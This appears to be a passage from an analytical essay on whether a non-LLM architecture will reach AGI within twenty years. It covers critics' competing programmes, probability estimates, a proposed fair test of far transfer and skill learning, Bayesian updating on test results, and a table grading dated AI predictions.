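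However, an inventor doesn't need the ability it is trying to build. Programmers who were mediocre at chess wrote programs that beat grandmasters. Patel's point about the long record of failure is stronger, though OpenAI's later mathematical manuscripts weaken it if the proofs are correct. But a new learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof, because many methods that work on small problems fail on large ones, and large tests are slow and expensive.

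One reader of Patel's essay argued that LLM agents only have to speed up ordinary research, not make a brilliant discovery. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at today's pace, then 5 to 15 years of work will remain after a few years. By then, the reader suggests, agents could write nearly all the code and interpret most experiments, which could compress the remaining work into one to three years. Finishing 15 years of work in three would require research to go five times as fast.

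The wait would fall from 15 years to about three only if that speed-up applied to nearly all of the research. If agents do half the work five times as fast, but the other half is held up by a lack of computers, robots or new ideas and goes no faster, the research takes 7.5 + 1.5 = 9 years. Even a modest contribution from LLMs could therefore take years off the wait.

Byrnes expects LLMs to help researchers find the new paradigm in the same way that programming libraries and search engines do. If he is wrong and LLMs find it largely by themselves, AGI would still come from another architecture, but in less than twenty years. The discovery would also count against the claim that LLMs cannot produce new reasoning.

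### Computing power and money

Alexander argues that a leading company could quickly give a new design enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. Byrnes, who thinks a gaming processor may be enough, doesn't expect computing power to be the obstacle either. But existing data centres suit some alternatives better than others. They would help to train larger versions of JEPA on video, but would be less help with an agent that learns from a single stream of experience, because the chips get much of their speed from processing many examples at once. They also can't make a robot gather experience in the physical world any faster.

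Most of the money is going to LLMs. Brown University (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that "literally hundreds of billions" depend on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, an idea he called "complete BS". AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Safe Superintelligence have together raised about $5.1 billion, which is 2.6% of $200 billion, the low end of his figure. Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion of that total and has not said whether its approach uses LLMs.

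The imbalance matters less for a conceptual breakthrough, which need not be expensive. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer. Money becomes important when someone has to turn an idea into a working system, and competition from LLMs makes that stage harder. As Byrnes points out, a new paradigm will struggle to get attention or earn much until it can do something that LLMs can't, and LLMs can do more every year. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, gives only a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading LLMs on a serious benchmark by 2028. It also reports that LeCun has indicated AMI Labs may have no product for around five years.

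Alexander thinks companies would quickly fund alternatives if LLMs stopped improving, but won't risk a new paradigm while larger LLMs keep getting better. He expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, and then progress at the old rate. This requires one of those proposals to be nearly ready. The alternatives have so far done well mostly on narrow tasks, so a few months looks optimistic.

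### Critics with different successors

LeCun, Sutton, Chollet, Hawkins and Marcus agree that LLMs are insufficient, but each backs a different successor. Several are optimistic about their own programme. Chollet has shortened his estimate from about ten years to about five, and Hawkins has said that a machine that thinks like a person could, optimistically, be a few years away.

They cannot all be right about which programme will reach AGI first. If each of the five gave his own a 50% chance of being first, the chances would add up to 250%, but the total can't exceed 100%. Some of this optimism probably comes from selection, since people rarely devote a career to a method they expect to fail. Their agreement that LLMs fall short therefore adds little to the case for twenty years.

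Several programmes are more likely to produce AGI than one. If five programmes each had an independent 10% chance of producing it within 20 years, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. The real figure would be lower if they all depend on solving the same problem. Continual learning is a likely candidate, since Sutton's agents need it and JEPA models don't yet have it.

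The programmes also have more in common than their leaders' arguments with each other suggest. LeCun and Sutton both want a system that predicts the results of its actions and plans with abstractions it has found for itself. They differ mainly over whether it should learn first from video or from reward. Chollet and Marcus both want explicit rules that people can read. A successful system might combine several of these ideas, but someone would still have to make them work together.

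LeCun and Byrnes also disagree about how the discovery will happen. LeCun says a problem this hard needs the whole scientific community, and that a small team working in secret "just can't possibly" solve it. Byrnes thinks a small group could solve it with little warning. More secrecy in AI companies will lengthen the wait if LeCun is right. If Byrnes is right, outsiders may see no signs of progress that would help them correct their estimates.

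### AGI in twenty years, or AGI by another route?

LLM systems may reach AGI before any of these programmes do. Demis Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years, according to The Decoder's article *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. The same article reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead work on Google's Gemini models, thinks they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, but that he would have called today's models AGI seven years ago.

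An invented example shows how much the route to AGI matters. Suppose LLM systems have a 60% chance of being able to reach AGI within 20 years, and another architecture has a 56% chance, which is the deep learning figure with no development time. Suppose also that the two are independent and that, if both would succeed, each is equally likely to be first.

| Outcome after 20 years | Calculation | Chance |
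|---|---|---|
| Another architecture reaches AGI first | 0.56 × 0.40 + ½ × 0.60 × 0.56 | 39% |
| LLM systems reach AGI first | 0.60 × 0.44 + ½ × 0.60 × 0.56 | 43% |
| Neither reaches AGI | 0.40 × 0.44 | 18% |

Someone with these beliefs should give AGI within twenty years an 82% chance, but only a 39% chance that another route gets there first. If development takes ten years, the other architecture's own chance of success drops from 56% to 38%, and its chance of being first to 27%. The two routes are also not fully independent. If LLM systems help to find a successor, their success makes the other route more likely to work, but also makes LLMs more likely to reach AGI first.

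If LLMs can never reach AGI, as Byrnes is nearly certain, they can't get there first, and a non-LLM architecture keeps its full 38% to 56% chance of producing the first AGI within twenty years. Twenty years is then a reasonable middle guess, as long as it comes with a range from about five years to fifty or more. If LLMs might reach AGI, a non-LLM system probably won't be the first AGI within twenty years, even if AGI itself is quite likely by then.

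## What evidence would count against the claim?

The chance that another architecture will produce the first AGI depends heavily on whether LLM systems can produce it. Critics and supporters of LLMs often see the same new result as support for their own side. Deciding in advance which results would count as evidence makes that harder to do.

| Claim | Would lower it | Would raise it | Often cited, but does neither |
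|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs lack far transfer and cannot acquire skills unaided | An LLM system learns a subject absent from its training about as fast as people do, and earlier training in an unrelated subject speeds it up | Over several model generations, LLM systems keep failing such tests while people pass them | A high score on a test that developers could practise for, or one silly mistake |
| The fault lies in the architecture, and nobody can repair it | Developers add a way to update the weights, and an LLM then masters a field that defeated the earlier version | LLM systems fail with every available addition, while another architecture succeeds with the same data and computing | The failure of a bare model with fixed weights |
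| Another architecture can supply both abilities | Several well-funded programmes run for years without transfer beyond one family of tasks | A system with no text pretraining learns one domain, then needs far fewer examples in an unrelated one | A record on one narrow task, or any failure by an LLM |
| That architecture will yield AGI in about twenty years | An LLM system reaches AGI first, or no alternative shows far transfer by the mid-2030s | By about 2030, one alternative keeps improving with scale in several unrelated domains | Survey dates for AGI by any route |

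An argument about driving that LeCun often uses belongs in the last column. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul in October that nobody has built a fully self-driving car, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. But the teenager has already spent about sixteen years seeing, moving and riding in cars, and nobody has shown a JEPA that learns to drive in a few hours either. The comparison suggests that machines are slow to learn physical skills, whatever their architecture.

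Bakshi argues that no single architectural advance can produce AGI, and gives numerical conditions for refuting five predictions. One prediction is that no single advance will bring proportional gains in both physical tasks and abstract reasoning within one model generation. It would be refuted if one release, with the same weights and no task-specific training, improved on both kinds of test by amounts within a factor of two of each other. This condition would test LeCun's programme as well as OpenAI's, but it can miss a broad advance when one test is already near its maximum score. Suppose a new model rises from 30% to 50% on robot tasks and from 96% to 98% on a mathematics test. The first gain is ten times the second only because the mathematics test had almost no room left for improvement, yet the prediction would not be refuted.

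### A fair test of transfer and skill learning

None of the experiments described so far meets all the conditions for a fair test, but a hypothetical one could. Researchers would make up a language with its own grammar and a simulated machine with unlabelled valves and switches. The two would differ in content and format but share one principle, that a general rule applies unless a more specific one overrides it.

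One copy of an LLM practises the grammar. A second copy practises a scrambled version, which has the same words and layout but random word endings. Both copies then get 200 attempts at running the machine, with no instructions, before taking a test. Two groups of people do the same. The scores might look like this:

| Learner | Machine score after the real grammar | Machine score after the scrambled grammar | Gain |
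|---|---|---|---|
| LLM system | 58% | 55% | 3 points |
| People | 66% | 57% | 9 points |

The scores after practice on the scrambled grammar measure skill acquisition, because that practice taught nothing useful about the machine. The LLM system scores almost as well as people here. The gains measure far transfer, and people gain three times as much as the LLM system. A critic could therefore be right about transfer but wrong about learning new skills.

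The experiment needs six conditions:

1. The researchers invent both domains after the model's training has ended, and check that a copy with no practice scores no better than chance. This rules out coverage.
2. Every learner gets the same number of attempts, and the researchers fix the computing budget in advance. This rules out a high score bought with millions of practice runs.
3. The control copy practises the scrambled grammar for just as long. This rules out gains that come from extra training or from learning how to format an answer.
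4. People learn from the same material on the same budget. This rules out a test in which the two domains have too little in common for anyone to transfer anything.
5. The researchers publish the harness before they invent the domains. This rules out help from a programmer who knows the task, like the Duke harness that suited one ARC-AGI-3 game and was useless on another.
6. All the learners return a month later, after other work, and take the test again. This rules out learning that disappears with the input, and would expose forgetting in a system that updates its weights.

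The human groups matter because people are not especially good at far transfer. In the early 1980s the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how to destroy a tumour with rays that would also harm healthy tissue. Some students had first read about a general who split his army and attacked a fortress from several directions. They did better than the others, but most missed the connection until someone told them to use the story.

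It is hard to decide what counts as the same budget. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, probably not far from a ten-year-old's time. The article estimates that a child's brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, while the model needs about 4 × 10¹¹ for each token. At those rates, the child uses 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations in 50 hours, enough for the model to process 450 million tokens. The article concludes that the model seems significantly more efficient at learning the game. But that count starts with the game and leaves out both the model's pretraining, which probably included walkthroughs of the game, and the child's ten years of life.

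The same author's harder forecast comes closer to a fair test. It is about whether an AI can win Slay the Spire 2, a computer card game, as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice. The AI may not have trained on guides to the game, must use a general-purpose harness, and gets about as much practice time as the person. By August 2026 no system had met this standard. One project's agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 runs two levels higher, even with a harness built for the game. The forecast includes no control copy or later retest, so a success would show skill acquisition but not far transfer.

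A reader of *A Bear Case*, a sceptical essay from 2025, proposed enrolling models in remote universities to see whether they could graduate unaided. This would test whether a system can keep learning for years, but it would fail the first condition for a test of transfer because the textbooks are already in LLMs' training data.

### How far should one result move a reader?

Bayes' rule calculates how much a result should change someone's confidence in a belief. It uses three numbers: how confident they were before the result, how likely the result was if the belief is true, and how likely it was if the belief is false. Suppose a reader is 60% sure that LLMs cannot do far transfer. If she is right, she thinks an LLM would still have a 10% chance of passing the test, because the test might have an unnoticed flaw. If she is wrong, she thinks the chance is 50%, because today's models might fail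 even if LLMs can do far transfer in principle.

belief after a success = (0.60 × 0.10) ÷ (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.50) = 0.06 ÷ 0.26 = 23%

belief after a failure = (0.60 × 0.90) ÷ (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50) = 0.54 ÷ 0.74 = 73%

A success lowers her belief by 37 points, while a failure raises it by only 13. The effect depends on the test:

| Test | Chance of success if LLMs cannot do it | Chance of success if they can | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
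|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair test | 10% | 50% | 23% | 73% |
| Test that developers could practise for | 40% | 50% | 55% | 64% |
| Rediscovering general relativity | 0.1% | 1% | 13% | 60% |

All the numbers are illustrative, but they help explain the argument over ARC-AGI-3. Someone who thinks practice could have produced GPT-6 Astra's score should barely change their mind, while someone who thinks the private games ruled that out should change it a lot. They disagree about the numbers in the first column.

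A second, independent success on a fair test would lower the reader's belief from 23% to 6%. A second success on the same kind of game would lower it much less, because any hidden flaw in the first test would probably affect both. The reader's initial belief also matters. Someone who began 99% sure that LLMs cannot do far transfer would still be 95% sure after one success, and no test result would change the mind of someone who began 100% sure.

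### Moving goalposts

Bakshi calls the ARC-AGI tests a moving goalpost. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the first version in December 2024, but the same kind of model scored low on the harder second version. Bakshi takes this as evidence that gains on one test do not carry over to the next. However, LLM systems have since passed 90% on the second version, and have taken less time to do well on each new version. The first version, from 2019, lasted about five years and the second about 16 months. Astra scored 62.7% on the third after six months, without the harness that OpenAI preferred. If models had to start again with each version, it is not obvious why this time would shrink, though developers may have put more effort into each new test.

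A critic can reasonably replace a test that proved too easy, but should then narrow the claim based on it. ARC Prize partly did this when it made an exception for reasoning models in well-covered domains with checkable answers. The narrower claim could still have been shown to be wrong, and it correctly allowed for the later successes in mathematics.

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) predicted that RL would not generalise meaningfully beyond domains with easily checked answers, and that LLMs would probably not "solve" mathematics. Ruthenis wrote that if LLMs did solve mathematics, this might invalidate the other predictions. OpenAI's several hundred solutions fall well short of that, but they are a reason to re-examine those predictions.

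Readers of the essay asked what else would change the author's mind. According to one of them, the answers included an LLM completing Pokémon in one go, and this reader objected that such a system would practically be AGI already. Another asked why Pokémon should require AGI. LLM systems have now completed two Pokémon games, so the second reader's doubt looks justified. A third suggested testing models on new computer games, and expected the models of the time to be hopeless at them. ARC-AGI-3 was such a test, and Astra did well on it 18 months later.

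LeCun's position is harder to test because some versions of it are stronger than others. The description of a May 2026 podcast episode, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), summarises his view that LLMs are a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that he said a month later that building better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". An LLM system that reached AGI in 2040 would refute the first statement but be consistent with the second.

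Supporters change the standard when they treat a benchmark as a measure of general ability. Even within one field, measured ability can depend heavily on the success rate chosen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The prediction covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At a 90% success rate, the post predicts a limit of hours or days. A supporter could quote the first figure and a critic the second for the same system.

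Some supporters also push back their predicted dates. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year or, if not, "next year for sure".

Even careful forecasters can change the measure after seeing a result. Planned Obsolescence asked whether an AI would play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, and added a comparison of computing power only when scoring the forecast. The author also counted a forecast about publishable mathematics papers as beaten "in spirit", though readers doubted that AI could write up the results well enough.

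### Predictions with dates

In the table below, most of the verdicts on predictions for 2025 come from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, and the verdicts on the two games come from Planned Obsolescence.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Victor Taelin, 2024 | His company will have AGI, defined as proving theorems as well as he can | End of 2025 | False |
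| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | False in the relevant sense |
| Testingthewaters, 2025 | A small model that constantly updates its weights matches GPT-4 | Within six months | False |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No system does more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Planned Obsolescence, 2026 | AI plays Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old (80% likely) | End of 2026 | Met by June |
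| Planned Obsolescence, 2026 | AI matches a top player at Slay the Spire 2 (20% likely) | End of 2026 | Not met by August |
| Yann LeCun, 2026 | The need for a new paradigm is obvious to everyone | Early 2027 | Open |
| Gary Marcus, for 2026 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Richard Sutton, 2025 | LLMs will not represent the leading edge of AI "for more than a decade" | About 2035 | Open |

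Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, but she points out that people who make bold short-term predictions tend to be optimists. She underestimated AI herself when she predicted in 2023 that models in 2025 would still fail some word puzzle that was easy for people and similar to one she had set. Planned Obsolescence estimates that in 2026 AI reached milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, but no AI had come close to organising a wedding.

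A missed forecast is weak evidence about whether an architecture can reach AGI. Someone who expects LLM systems to reach AGI in 2032 and someone who thinks they never will would both have predicted that Musk's forecast for 2025 would fail. Testingthewaters' failed forecast is also weak evidence about whether continual learning will ever work.

Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He graded them himself, and many were safe. Predictions that both sides would make can come true without favouring either. *Review of past predictions*, which Marcus published at the start of 2025, gives the full list, including five predictions about profits, regulation, safety institutes, lawsuits and electricity. He also predicted that AI would go on making things up and reasoning incorrectly, which most supporters expected too.

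Marcus's bet with Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is more informative because they disagreed. In December 2024 they listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert and four would challenge the most capable people. AI therefore has to do at least two from the hardest group, which includes writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery. Brundage staked $20,000 against $2,000, so he needs at least a 20,000 ÷ 22,000 = 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

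One task in the bet is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and to solve original puzzles in it. This sounds like autonomous skill acquisition, but a success might depend heavily on human help, because the rules allow roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work to prepare for each task. The bet also leaves out physical tasks, so winning it would not answer LeCun's main objection.

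LeCun's own prediction for early 2027 is hard to judge. 鉅亨網 quotes him as saying that the need for a new paradigm will be obvious to everyone, while the podcast's description says that the industry will recognise the shift. Nobody has said how to measure either. Most respondents to the AAAI survey already doubted that scaling alone would yield AGI, so by a loose standard the prediction was nearly true before he made it. A stricter test would be to ask AI researchers in early 2027 whether any additions would let LLM systems reach AGI, and to count the prediction as correct if, say, 90% answered no.

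### What would count against the alternatives

LeCun made more useful predictions about his own work in the same interview, according to Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, an automatic summary whose wording may not be exact. He expected a general method for training hierarchical world models within a year (by May 2027), and demonstrations in robotics, industrial process control and health care within 12 to 18 months (by about November 2027).

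The demonstrations will be evidence of transfer only if learning in one field helps in another. If AMI Labs trains a separate model from scratch for each customer, it may build a good business without showing that world models generalise. It would be much stronger evidence if a model trained on robot arms then learned to control a chemical plant from a tenth of the recordings that an untrained copy needed. AMI Labs could publish that comparison even if its customers' data had to stay private.

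Bayes' rule also shows how long to wait for a demonstration. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that world models can produce far transfer. If they can, she sees a 10% chance of a convincing demonstration within one year and a 60% chance within five. If they can't, she sees a 1% chance of a misleading success within one year and a 5% chance within five.

belief after one year without a demonstration = (0.50 × 0.90) ÷ (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.99) = 48%

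belief after five years without one = (0.50 × 0.40) ÷ (0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 30%

LeCun has said that human-level intelligence is "not going to happen next year", so AMI Labs' lack of products in its first year is very weak evidence against the claim. If the company still has no products in 2031, that would be much stronger evidence.

The other programmes need different tests. If Sutton and Javed's combined method against forgetting still works only on small networks in 2030, that would count against the plan for OaK. Ineffable Intelligence should be able to show an agent that starts with no human data and earns its first rewards outside a game. Ndea needs to show that program operations discovered in one domain shorten the search in an unrelated one. The Thousand Brains Project has to show that learning 50 mugs helps its system learn the next one, and then that its knowledge of objects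 helps with something abstract, such as arithmetic.
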